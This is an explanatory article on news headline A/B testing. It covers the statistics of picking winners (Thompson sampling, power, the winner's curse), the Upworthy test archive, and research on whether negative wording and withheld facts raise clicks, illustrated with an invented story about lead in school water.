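# Optimised headlines and the manipulation of human attention

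## What does it mean to optimise a headline for attention?

Headline optimisation is the practice of writing several headlines for one story, showing them to different readers, and keeping the one that draws the most clicks. News publishers do this on their homepages, and people who run social media accounts do much the same with posts. The argument for it is that a story can't inform people who don't open it. The worry is that, although a headline may win by being clearer, it may also win by frightening people or giving them a false idea of the facts.

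### Five headlines for one story

Take an invented story. City inspectors test the drinking water at 40 schools and find lead above the legal limit at three of them, all on the East Side. An editor could run the story under any of these headlines:

| Version | Headline | What a reader learns without clicking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Lead above legal limit at 3 of 40 city schools, inspectors find | The finding and its scale |
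| Negative | Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools | The finding in harsher words, without the 37 schools that passed |
| Withholding | Inspectors tested the water at 40 city schools. Here's what they found | That tests took place, but not the result |
| Group appeal | East Siders, the three schools with lead in the water are all ours | The finding, and that it has hit "us" |
| Misleading | City schools are poisoning children with lead | A falsehood: three schools have become all of them, and a failed water test has become poisoning |

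Each time one of these headlines appears to one reader, the publisher records an impression. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, so a headline with 2,000 impressions and 60 clicks has a rate of 3%. An A/B test is an experiment that shows people different versions at random and compares what they do. Suppose the plain headline goes to 1,000 readers and gets 30 clicks, while the withholding headline goes to another 1,000 and gets 40. Because chance decided who saw which, the two groups of readers should be alike, and any gap too large to be luck must come from the wording. (Whether 30 against 40 is too large to be luck is a statistical question, and testing systems have rules for it.)

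Engagement is a wider term for recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A parent who opens the story, reads for three minutes and forwards it to other parents has engaged far more than one who leaves at once, but each counts as one click in the click-through rate. *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, published by Chartbeat, which sells headline testing, therefore separately counts "engaged clicks", or clicks that lead to sustained active reading.

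A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in attention or judgement that can lead a person away from the facts or from their own aims. For example, a parent who reads "toxic lead" might conclude that most of the city's schools have bad water. One parent's mistake is not a bias, but if readers regularly err in that direction after reading that kind of wording, the error is a bias, and a headline writer can use it.

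Clickbait is a headline that wins clicks by exaggerating or withholding what the story says, or by misleading readers about it, but definitions vary. The political scientist Kevin Munger (2019), in *All the News That’s Fit to Click*, records that Merriam-Webster added the word in 2015 with a definition that stresses the linked content, which is "of dubious value or interest". Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment*, found no single concise definition in the research literature and treat the word as an umbrella term for many techniques. Researchers often detect clickbait by counting features such as pronouns and question words, so an honest headline like "Why three schools are getting new pipes" scores as partly clickbait.

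### Why clicks pay

Clicks help publishers earn money from both advertising and subscriptions. Advertisers pay for clicks, and *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) describes click-based advertising as the primary business model of online news, with only a few publications relying on subscriptions. Publishers that sell subscriptions also want clicks, because some casual visitors later subscribe. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) calls reader clicks the wide end of the funnel that leads to subscriptions. A publisher's mix of advertising and subscription revenue probably affects how far it will go to attract clicks. In *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), the blogger tjcx reports that the newspaper drew 62% of its revenue from subscriptions and 27% from advertising, and suggests that a front page full of clickbait would scare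 off potential subscribers.

Publishers were optimising headlines for attention before the internet. In the late nineteenth century, cheap paper and high-volume presses let American city newspapers sell copies on the street instead of by subscription, and according to Munger, publishers redesigned their headlines to grab as much attention as possible. Subscriptions ease that pressure because subscribers have already paid for the whole paper. On a social network, a link appears without the rest of the publication, and each story, in Munger's words, "stands alone, competing for attention" with every other story on the internet. Munger offers this as economic theory, without new data, but the survey evidence fits it. The Reuters Institute (2026) reported that social media and video networks had overtaken publishers' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news. The figures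 were 54% and 51%, from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). *Utility and media choice*, a paper on how people select media, points out that even people who go to a homepage still have to pick an article.

Kuiken and colleagues argue that print headlines mainly helped people scanning a page see what each article was about, whereas online headlines have to make people curious enough to open the article. They studied Blendle, a Dutch service that sold single newspaper articles and whose editors rewrote print headlines for a daily newsletter. For example, the editors changed "How predictable is the weather?" to "Why is the weather forecast so often wrong?" Click-through rates rose sharply after the rewriting began, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule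 out other causes.

Upworthy, which Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley founded in March 2012, took this furthest. Its writers specialised in headlines that held back the outcome of the story. Within two years it had more than 80 million visitors a month, more than the New York Times or the Washington Post. In November 2013 Facebook, the source of much of that traffic, announced that it would penalise deceptive headlines in its ranking, and a year later Upworthy was down to 20 million. Munger uses the case to show how completely a publisher can depend on one platform's rules.

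### How newsrooms took up testing

*Designing from data* (2013), published in August of that year by Knight Lab, a journalism and software group at Northwestern University, described how news organisations used A/B tests on page layout and headline style. The New York Times assigned a two-person team to such testing in April 2016, by which time it was standard practice in digital media, according to Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines*. Mark Bulik, the editor who ran the operation, thought headlines had always been meant to draw readers in and should do so while staying "true to the story". In remarks quoted by MediaShift (2017), he wrote that the new development was editors' ability to measure how compelling a headline was and test it against alternatives.

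The best count of headline tests comes from Chartbeat's records, which Hagar and colleagues analysed. Between April 2015 and April 2020, publishers ran 1,023,996 tests on 1,314 web domains through Chartbeat's system alone, or about 550 a day. A few publishers account for much of the volume. In the cleaned data, the median site had run 19 tests, while a couple of sites had run tens of thousands. More recently, companies that sell testing tools have added AI-written headlines. Parse.ly's *From beta to launch* (2025) announced such a feature for all its customers, though in Chartbeat's data for the first half of 2025, tests without AI suggestions still outnumbered tests with them by ten to one.

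Outsiders can see some of this from public pages. tjcx wrote a script that read the New York Times homepage every five minutes for three weeks in early 2021, and found more than one headline on about 29% of articles. Some of those changes were corrections or updates rather than tests. *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (Guo, Kondracki and colleagues, 2022) followed 411,070 articles from 19 outlets over six months of 2021 and found that 7.5% of the headlines changed after publication. The figure was 19% for the New York Times and 44% for BuzzFeed. The study took headlines from article pages, where a homepage test may not appear, which probably explains part of why its figure for the Times is lower than tjcx's.

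*Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) is based on interviews in 2018 with ten people, nine from US newsrooms and one from a company that supplied testing tools. Five of the newsrooms had a formal testing system, three adjusted headlines by hand and watched the traffic, and one was still building a system. In a typical test, a writer or editor enters two to five headlines, and the system shows them to different portions of the homepage audience until one is clearly ahead. In two newsrooms, the system then published the winner automatically. In the others, editors often made the final choice.

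The goal in every case was more traffic. The people in charge of the tool, whom Hagar and Diakopoulos call "optimizers", mostly worked in audience development, strategy or social media, and test results strengthened their position in arguments with editors. One of them described reader data as an "objective third party" that neither side disputed. Newsrooms also turned results into house rules, such as including a number, naming important people, or starting an explanatory headline with "how" or "why". These rules did not conflict between newsrooms. Writers apply the lessons to all their other stories, so testing influences many more stories than the ones tested.

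Some interviewees had cut back on testing because, once they knew the rules, further tests taught them little. Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* reports from the company's own research that the value of testing grows, but Chartbeat has an obvious interest in that answer. Some smaller sites had stopped testing because they had too few readers to get a meaningful result.

Editors could veto headlines that were inaccurate or missed the point of the story. In the school-water case they would veto "City schools are poisoning children with lead", and a strict editor might also veto the headline that withholds the result. Clicks alone would decide among the other three. The interviewees saw little wrong with this. They regarded every version that reached a test as a valid account of the story, and Hagar and Diakopoulos found no concern among them that testing might favour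 one framing of events over another. Eight of the ten disliked clickbait, and the interviewees tended to describe it as a fashion that had passed. Only one mentioned that testing can encourage it, recalling reporters who deliberately wrote "very clickbaity" headlines to win tests. The sample was small and included no reporters, and the researchers did not watch the work itself, so the lack of conflict the interviewees described may partly reflect their own optimism.

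### Two decades of headlines

If publishers run thousands of tests a week and learn from them, headlines in general might drift towards whatever wins those tests. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) looked for such a drift in about 40 million English-language headlines. Roughly 9 million came from four outlets with long records: the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia. The rest came from a collection that starts in 2010 and covers news sites in 20 countries. For comparison, the researchers added Upworthy's headlines, as examples of clickbait, and more than two million titles of scientific preprints, as examples of something very different.

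Software recorded the length of each headline, its tone, and whether it contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word. It also recorded whether the headline was a full sentence or a bare noun phrase, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers" from the New York Times. The researchers then related each feature, one at a time, to the year of publication.

Headlines grew longer by roughly a quarter of a word a year. Verbs, pronouns and question words became more common, while headlines consisting of a noun phrase, about half of those in the New York Times in 2000, became less common. Negative headlines became more frequent and positive ones less so, while preprint titles showed the opposite trend. On many measures, news headlines became less like preprint titles and more like Upworthy headlines, one of which ended with "That Backfired For Her" after describing a librarian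 who refused a boy books because of his skin colour.

The trends were nearly the same at more reliable and less reliable outlets. The researchers used reliability ratings from Ad Fontes Media to compare a higher group, which included the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, with a lower one, which included the Daily Mail and the New York Post. They left out the two lowest grades, so the trends may have been different at the least reliable sites. Political leaning made more difference, with negative headlines increasing most at right-leaning outlets. The same trends appeared within separate sections of the New York Times, from sport to world news, so a shift towards grimmer topics does not explain them, at least at that paper.

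The Max Planck Society's press release for the study, *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, presents the change as cultural selection, in which wording that succeeds in the online competition for attention spreads, sometimes without writers or readers noticing. Nickl and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they consider adaptation to the online environment a reasonable interpretation but write that they "can only speculate" about the underlying processes.

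This caution is justified because the year of publication also reflects everything else that changed over time. Print space was scarce and rewarded brevity, while web pages have no such limit, so headlines could have grown longer without any testing. Writers also copy one another and have their own habits. The paper cites the Blendle research, in which journalists lengthened headlines for online readers even though length made no difference to the click-through rate. The study period begins in 2000, but the New York Times set up its testing team only in 2016, so testing there cannot explain earlier changes. To isolate the effect of testing, a researcher would need to compare outlets that adopted it with similar outlets that did not, and the headline collections do not record which outlets tested which headlines.

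### Attention, bias and harm

Arguments about optimised headlines often run three questions together. Does a technique win attention? Does it exploit a bias? Does it do harm?

An A/B test can show which headline attracts more attention, at least among one site's readers. It cannot show that a headline exploited anyone, because people click for good reasons as well as bad ones. A parent with a child at an East Side school has good reason to open the water story, and the headline addressed to East Siders may get more clicks because it helps that parent find it. To show that a headline exploits a bias, a researcher needs evidence about readers' judgement, for example that the wording led them to get the facts wrong or to spend time in a way they would reject on reflection. Whether exploiting a bias is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers still dispute.

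Harm can vary independently of both. The misleading headline might lose its test badly and still do damage while the test ran, since most people who see a headline never click on it, and some of them would go on believing that the city's schools are poisoning children. A headline can also draw clicks and have little lasting effect. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the 2019 paper on clickbait and advertising, found that reading clickbait headlines did not affect polarization, the information people retained, or their trust in the media. That is evidence against those three harms, but it does not show whether readers who clicked felt afterwards that the story had been worth their time.

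## How does a test pick the winning headline?

In the simplest kind of headline test, every version gets an equal share of readers until the test ends, and everyone who arrives later sees the winner. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test on Yahoo's front page. For the first hour after publication, each headline had an equal chance of appearing, and the one with the highest click-through rate then ran for the rest of the article's life.

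Random assignment matters because the audience changes from hour to hour. If the plain headline about the school water ran in the morning and the negative one in the evening, a gap in clicks could come from the audience instead of the wording. Testing tools also have to handle returning visitors. Radke (2025) explains in *How Headline Testing works* that Parse.ly's tool stores the assigned headline in the visitor's browser, so they see the same wording when they return. The tool counts only the first impression and the first click.

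A test also needs a rule for when to stop. The textbook rule is to fix the number of impressions in advance and declare a winner only if two equally good headlines would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in fewer than 5% of tests. If one headline gets 40 clicks and the other gets 30, from 1,000 readers each, the gap is far too small, because equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in about 22% of tests. An editor who instead keeps checking the results, and stops as soon as the gap looks convincing, is more likely to declare a false winner, because each check is another opportunity to mistake a random gap for a real one.

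When headlines are shown to equal shares of readers, many people see the weaker ones while the test runs. At Yahoo, the first hour accounted for 24% of all impressions. The result may also go out of date. Mao and colleagues found that the winners' click-through rates differed by 12% on average between the test hour and the period after it.

### Moving readers during the test

During a test, a bandit algorithm sends more traffic to the headlines that are doing well, so fewer readers see the weaker ones. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. Chartbeat and Parse.ly use a method called Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933.

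Suppose the plain and negative headlines have each had 1,000 impressions, and the plain one has 15 clicks and the negative one 22. The software represents what it has recorded about each headline as a probability curve over possible click-through rates. Before the test the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 100% counts as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After c clicks in n impressions, the curve becomes

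Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c)

which is Beta(16, 986) for the plain headline and Beta(23, 979) for the negative one. The curves peak near 1.5% and 2.2%, but they overlap a good deal. For each new visitor, the software draws one random rate from each curve and displays the headline with the higher draw. The negative headline has the higher draw about 87% of the time, so it gets about 87% of the next traffic. As *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains, that share equals the probability, given the results so far, that the headline really is the best one.

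The remaining 13% keeps the plain headline in the running. Say the next 1,000 visitors split 870 to 130, and the plain headline happens to do well with its small share:

| Stage | Plain headline | Negative headline | Negative headline's share of the next traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | No data | No data | 50% |
| After 2,000 visitors | 15 clicks from 1,000 | 22 clicks from 1,000 | 87% |
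| After 3,000 visitors | 20 clicks from 1,130 | 40 clicks from 1,870 | 74% |

Yahoo's engineers proposed updating the curves every five minutes for 48 hours. In their simulation, this brought in 13.5% more clicks than the equal split during the first hour and 3.7% more over the articles' lifetimes. The simulation fixed each headline's click-through rate at its value in the test hour, so live results could be better or worse.

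Without a stopping rule, Thompson sampling can take a very long time to separate two headlines that are about equally good. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* notes that the delay doesn't hurt traffic, but newsrooms want tests to finish. Chartbeat therefore uses two stopping rules. A headline wins when the probability that it is the best reaches 95%. After 20 minutes, the leader can also win if there is a 95% probability that no other version beats it by more than 25%. A winner under the 20-minute rule may well be slightly worse than one of the losers. Parse.ly instead grades its results. It rates a headline with an 87% chance of being the best as "fair", meaning that editors should consider it but use their own judgement.

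To discourage clickbait, Chartbeat's software also factors in whether readers stayed, counting a click as a "quality click" after 15 seconds of active reading.

### The Upworthy archive

Most publishers keep their test results private. The large exception is Upworthy. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) turned the site's records into a public dataset of 32,487 tests that it ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The tests had 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks.

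Each Upworthy test compared several "packages" for one story. A package is a headline with an image and sometimes a line of descriptive text. Since the image could change along with the headline, researchers who want to isolate the effect of the wording compare only packages that share an image. The archive doesn't contain the images, but it has a code for each.

The editors ran these tests to get traffic, not to do science. They watched a dashboard and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough, never working out in advance how many readers it needed. They sometimes published a package that had lost. The dashboard showed a figure called "significance", which compared a package with packages from earlier tests and was not statistical significance. The engineers kept changing how they calculated it.

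The archive holds only totals for each package, not data on individual readers. This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from using the archive to find out whether parents reacted differently from other people, or whether the same readers kept clicking on frightening headlines. The audience also changed from test to test. When a story about a celebrity spread on social media, the celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the audience in whatever test was running. Some packages sat at the bottom of a page, so some of their "impressions" came from visitors who never scrolled that far.

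With so many headlines, a researcher who tries enough words will find some that seem to raise clicks just by chance. The archive's creators therefore divided it at random, week by week, into three parts. The exploratory part has 4,873 tests with 22,666 packages, which researchers can search freely for patterns. The confirmatory part has 22,743 tests with 105,551 packages, which they can use to check whether a pattern holds up in fresh data. The creators reserved the third part, of 4,871 tests, for a study of research methods. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's website, the whole dataset has been open since August 2021.

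Matias (2024) reports a serious fault in the archive. A scholar had noticed that the packages in some tests received more unequal numbers of impressions than random assignment should produce. The imbalances fell between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 and varied with the hour at which Upworthy had published the test. The most likely cause is a cache, a service that stores ready-made copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software still chose packages at random, but the cache probably served everyone the same copy, containing one package, until that copy expired. Readers at one time of day therefore saw one package and later readers saw another, which is the morning-and-evening problem that random assignment is meant to prevent.

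In a formal correction, Matias and colleagues estimate that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, are at risk. They advise against using data from those months to study cause and effect, and newer work such as *TEA-Time* (2026) leaves them out. All seven teams that had already published causal research based on the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially. Matias thinks this is because the other 78% of the tests were enough to support the results. It probably also helped that the cache had no connection with the headlines' wording. Such a fault can make the wrong headline win any one test, but there is no reason to expect it to favour, say, negative headlines over thousands of tests.

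### How much of a win is luck

Luck affects properly randomised tests too, and the archive's totals give an idea of how much. Its 538 million impressions were spread over 150,817 packages, an average of about 3,570 each, with a click-through rate of 1.5%. The typical test had a similar number of impressions per package. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading on a social network* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of four packages, 14,342 impressions and 201 clicks per test.

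How small a difference can a test of that size detect? Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule of thumb for the number of people each version needs:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to be able to detect, and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The rule assumes the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five. For clicks, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the click-through rate. If L is the relative lift, then δ = pL, and the rule becomes

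n ≈ 16(1 − p) / (pL²)

With p = 1.5% and n = 3,570, L is about 54%, so a typical Upworthy test could reliably detect a difference only if one headline's click rate was about one and a half times another's. Detecting a 10% lift would need about 105,000 impressions per version. Detecting a 2.3% lift, the average effect that researchers later found for one extra negative word in this archive, would need about 2 million. Today's tests can be larger, but they still can't reliably detect small lifts. In Chartbeat's own example, 39,084 visitors saw the winning headline and 1.12% of them clicked. Even if every version had that many visitors, the smallest lift the test could reliably detect would be about 19%.

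A test that is too small still produces a leader. If the negative headline really were 2.3% better than the plain one, and each had 3,570 impressions, the negative headline would finish ahead about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

The leader will also tend to look better than it is. Each headline's measured rate is its true rate plus some luck, good or bad, and picking the highest measured rate favours headlines that had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, state it for two versions as

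E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true rates and the hats mark the measured ones. On average, the best measured rate is at least as high as the best true rate, and when the versions are close it is clearly higher. For k equally good headlines, the expected exaggeration, as a fraction of the true rate, is roughly

c × √((1 − p) / (pn))

where c depends on the number of headlines and is about 1.03 for four of them. The square root is 0.136 for a typical Upworthy package, so the best of four equally good packages will look about 14% better than its true rate. With ten versions, the most that Parse.ly allows, the figure would be 21%.

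A 2023 paper reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, in an experiment with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large sites with more than 7 million users in total and found a combined lift of 0.21%, too small to distinguish from zero. They note that lifts in online experiments are typically below 1%. Rewriting a headline changes far more than rounding a button does, so headline effects can be larger, but small tests exaggerate them in the same way.

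It is still sensible for a publisher to pick the leading headline, even when its reported lift is badly inflated. Berman and colleagues separate the error in the winner's estimated rate from regret, the loss from publishing something other than the truly best version. Regret depends only on which headline the editor publishes. If four headlines are equally good, the editor loses nothing by choosing the lucky one, and if one is far better, it will probably win. An editor who also wants an accurate estimate of the lift can choose the winner with half of the data and measure it with the other half, or pull every result towards the test's average. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best for every purpose.

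### Predicting winners from the words

If certain kinds of wording reliably won, a computer could pick winners from the text alone. Hagar and colleagues tried this with Chartbeat's records. From about a million tests, they kept the 140,918 that were in English and had ended with a winner at 95% confidence. They trained a statistical model on three quarters of these tests and used it to pick the winners in the rest. The model used each headline's length, grammar, tone, individual words and a numerical representation of its meaning, along with the test's site and date.

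The researchers estimated how well any such model could do by looking at 4,698 cases in which publishers had tested the same set of headlines more than once. If the winner changes from one test to the next, something besides the wording must have affected the outcome.

| Headlines in the test | Random guess | Model picks the winner | Repeated tests agree on the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 74% |
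| 3 | 33% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 56% |

For two headlines, the model performed a little less than halfway between guessing and the estimated ceiling. Wording matters, but much of the result depends on other things. Hagar and colleagues emphasise the audience and the circumstances of the test. Only one test in each repeated set had to reach 95% confidence, so luck must also account for some of the result, and the ceiling is only a rough estimate.

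No single feature of the wording was strongly correlated with success. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the strongest correlations were 0.052 for the word "this" and 0.045 for "here", both familiar from clickbait ("here's why"). Most of the model's predictive power came from the numerical representation of meaning, which is hard to translate into advice for writers. Newer language models are better at telling clear winners from clear losers. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained one on Upworthy's clicks that chose correctly in 86.5% of such pairs, though it identified the top headline of a whole test only 46% of the time.

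Although these correlations are weak, the median winner in the Chartbeat data had a click-through rate 23% above the average of its test. In a test of two headlines, that would put it about 60% above the loser. But the researchers had discarded every test without a clear winner, which favoured tests where the gap was large or had been widened by chance. When they put back tests that had ended under the looser 20-minute rule, the median fell from 23% to 19%. A headline can also win by a wide margin for reasons specific to its story. "Three schools on the East Side" may do very well on a local site that day without helping an editor choose a headline for the next story.

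### What click counts can pick up about people

A testing system can exploit a cognitive bias even if nobody designed it to and the editor has never heard of the bias. If the words "toxic lead" make parents overestimate the danger, and more of them click as a result, Thompson sampling will send the negative headline more traffic. The software has only the two counts, so it would do the same if the headline were winning because it was clearer.

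In a single test, the software can only choose among the headlines that people wrote, and its counts start again from zero with the next story. A bias becomes a habit only if someone applies the results to later headlines. Newsrooms do this when they turn results into house rules, and companies do it when they train models on old tests. The more tests they have, the more reliable these lessons are. To detect an average lift of 2.3%, a publisher would have to pool roughly 560 two-headline tests of Upworthy's typical size, all comparing the same kind of wording. The median site in Chartbeat's data, with 19 tests of any kind, could still detect very large effects, but any rule it drew about small ones would probably reflect chance. Upworthy had enough tests to detect small effects, as does a company that stores the results of hundreds of publishers.

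Ottaviani and colleagues simulated a social network and found that adding an A/B tester made the headlines in circulation more alike, because the tester kept reusing features that had done well early on and dropped the others. These results are preliminary and come from a simple model, in which every simulated person reacts to a headline in the same way and shares whatever they click on, so they show only that A/B testing could make headlines more alike in this way.

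More data would reduce the role of chance in the result, but it would not separate the parents who misjudged the risk from those who had good reason to click. Counting only readers who stay for 15 seconds wouldn't separate them either, since a frightened parent may read to the end.

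## Do emotional words and withheld facts win clicks?

Researchers have pooled thousands of headline tests to study two techniques that critics often call exploitative. One is adding negative or emotional words, and the other is withholding the story's main fact.

### Negative words at Upworthy

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed the 22,743 tests in the confirmatory part of the Upworthy archive. A journal had accepted their hypotheses and methods before they saw these tests. They removed tests in which the headline never varied, which left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions.

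Software compared every word in the headlines with a list of 620 positive words, such as "love" and "pretty", and a list of 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad". If a word like "not" appeared within the three words before a listed word, the software switched the listed word's category, so "not happy" counted as negative. Word lists lead to mistakes, and in one headline the software counted the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive. When eight people rated a sample of headlines, their ratings matched the software's only loosely, with a correlation of 0.3.

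The researchers then estimated the probability p that a reader would click:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (share of positive words) + b₂ × (share of negative words) + controls

The term a differs from test to test because some stories interest people more than others. The controls are the headline's length, its complexity, and how long Upworthy had been running. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

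These are relative lifts, and the baseline is low. The 22,743 tests produced about 5.7 million clicks from 370 million impressions, or roughly 1,540 clicks per 100,000 impressions. A 2.3% lift adds about 35 clicks to that rate. One more negative word in every headline would have brought in about 130,000 extra clicks in total, which is worth having for a publisher, but it would not have changed what the vast majority of readers did.

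The finding holds up well within Upworthy's data. According to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*, the paper combines the work of two teams that had submitted almost identical results to the same journal in the same week. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used a different method on the same archive. They paired headlines that shared a story and an image, forming 24,333 pairs, and checked which features were more common in the headline with more clicks. Negative words helped again, while positive words had no significant effect. Their estimate implies that a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise similar one without it about 54 or 55 times in 100. All their language features together could be used to identify the headline with more clicks 54.4% of the time.

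It is harder to say that the negative word itself caused the extra clicks. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to readers, but its editors chose the words, and a headline with a negative word usually differed from its rivals in other ways. *Causal text*, a paper on measuring the effects of wording, raises this problem for headline experiments in general. In one Upworthy test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work, with a boss trying to silence them, had a click-through rate of 0.92%. Another headline for the same story asked people who "support our troops" to sacrifice 12 minutes, and had a rate of 0.21%. The first contains a negative word, but it also reveals what the story is about, which the second does not.

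### Sadness, fear, anger and joy

Robertson and colleagues expected words expressing anger, fear and sadness to raise clicks and words expressing joy to lower them. They used a second word list to calculate what share of a headline's emotional words belonged to each emotion. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the share of sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in joy words lowered the odds by 0.9%, and in fear words by 0.7%, contrary to the prediction for fear. The estimate for anger was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a small effect.

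The result for fear counts against the idea that optimised headlines win by frightening people, but the analysis only compared fear with other emotions. It left out headlines with no emotional words, and the shares of the different emotions always add up to 100%. A frightening headline could therefore lose to a sad one and still beat a neutral one.

Different emotions also seem to matter after the click. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes research in which anxious, exciting and hopeful language encouraged people to keep reading, while sad language discouraged them. Publishers may therefore learn to use sadness if they count only clicks, but anxiety if they reward reading time.

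*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) examined 95,282 articles from four US and UK news sites and found that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative ones. That is a far larger difference than Upworthy's 2.3%, but the study compared different articles instead of different headlines for the same article, so people may have been responding to the events. Sharing also differs from clicking, which is private. Robertson and colleagues add that sharing is public, and people choose what to share partly for the impression it makes.

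### No average effect across 398 news sites

Upworthy was a single, unusual site. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* drew on more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and found that negative wording had no effect on engagement on average. The effect varied greatly between platforms, with a typical difference in the statistical model about 17 times as large as the average effect. This variation makes the average hard to measure precisely, so a small positive average effect remains possible.

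The researchers ran five preregistered experiments with 8,369 participants to find out why the sites differed. They found that it mattered whether people wanted credible information or enjoyment. The results did not support two other explanations, that the sites covered different subjects or that readers had different expectations of each site.

In one experiment, some participants imagined browsing for facts and reliable reporting, others imagined looking for something fun to read, and still others said which of the two they usually preferred. Everyone then rated how likely they were to read stories under headlines of varying harshness. The mildest headline for a budget story was "Congress Passes Budget in Close Vote After Intense Discussions", and the harshest was "Congress Reeks of Chaos and Contempt as Budget Scrapes By Amid Rage". A later experiment also asked whether each headline seemed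 manipulative, or like a trick to get clicks.

People who wanted credible news tended to see negative language as a sign that the writer was trying to manipulate them, which made them less willing to read the story, even on important subjects such as vaccine safety. For people who wanted enjoyment, the same language could make a story more appealing.

If this is right, the two findings are compatible. Negative words could gain clicks at Upworthy, whose readers probably came mostly to be entertained or moved, and lose them at a site whose readers came for facts, so the average over hundreds of sites could be close to zero. At Upworthy, Robertson and colleagues found the strongest effect of negative words in stories about government and the economy, where one might expect people to care most about credibility. That fits the account only if the goal depends on the reader rather than the story's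 subject. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* does conclude that different sites attract audiences with different goals.

The explanation is incomplete because nobody has yet shown that the sites where negative wording fails are the ones with the most credibility-seeking readers. The field data on clicks don't include readers' goals, and the experiments that examined goals didn't measure real clicks.

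Two other differences may contribute. Robertson and colleagues estimated the effect of one extra word, while the harshest headlines in the experiments contained several. Readers who accept "bad" may be put off by "reeks of chaos and contempt". The Upworthy tests also date from 2013 to 2015, and click-through rates fell steadily as the site aged. Robertson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the site's style worked best while it was new. Readers who have since seen thousands of such headlines may be quicker to distrust them.

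A rule that a newsroom learns from another site's tests may not work on its own site. An editor who adds negative words to headlines after reading about Upworthy could lose clicks as easily as gain them.

### The curiosity gap

Withholding a story's outcome can win clicks, and the usual explanation comes from the economist George Loewenstein. He proposed in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. On this account, readers click to close the gap.

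For a headline to create such a gap, readers must learn enough to have a question, but not so much that the headline answers it. The school-water story shows the range:

| Headline | What a parent may still want to know |
| --- | --- |
| You won't believe what inspectors just found | Very little, because the subject could be anything |
| Inspectors tested the water at 40 city schools. Here's what they found | Whether the water is safe |
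| Three city schools have lead in their water. Is yours one of them? | Whether their own child is affected |
| Lead above legal limit at 3 of 40 city schools, inspectors find | Which three schools |

Even a plain headline leaves questions unanswered, because no headline can contain the whole story. Headlines therefore differ in how large a curiosity gap they create, and the vaguest headline does not necessarily create the most curiosity.

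Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used thousands of Upworthy's experiments to test psychological ideas about what makes people engage with a message. They discuss forward reference, in which a headline mentions something that only the article identifies. Their example is "This is what happened when he said sorry!", where the reader doesn't know what "this" is or who "he" is. Forward reference may explain the slight advantage of "this" and "here" in Chartbeat's records. At Upworthy, Gligorić and colleagues found that headlines with words such as "he", "she" or "it" did better than headlines without them. They estimated that such a headline would win about 55 times in 100. But a pronoun may attract readers for another reason, such as signalling that the story is about a person.

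Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) note in *When curiosity gaps backfire* that laboratory and field experiments on the curiosity gap, which compare vague headlines with ones that summarise the article, have produced conflicting results. They suspected that part of the problem was sorting headlines into just two groups, so they developed software that scores how concrete a headline is on a continuous scale. They found that more concrete headlines could have either higher or lower click-through rates. Loewenstein's theory would predict this. Adding a fact to "You won't believe what inspectors just found" gives the reader something to be curious about, but adding the result to "Here's what they found" removes the reason to click.

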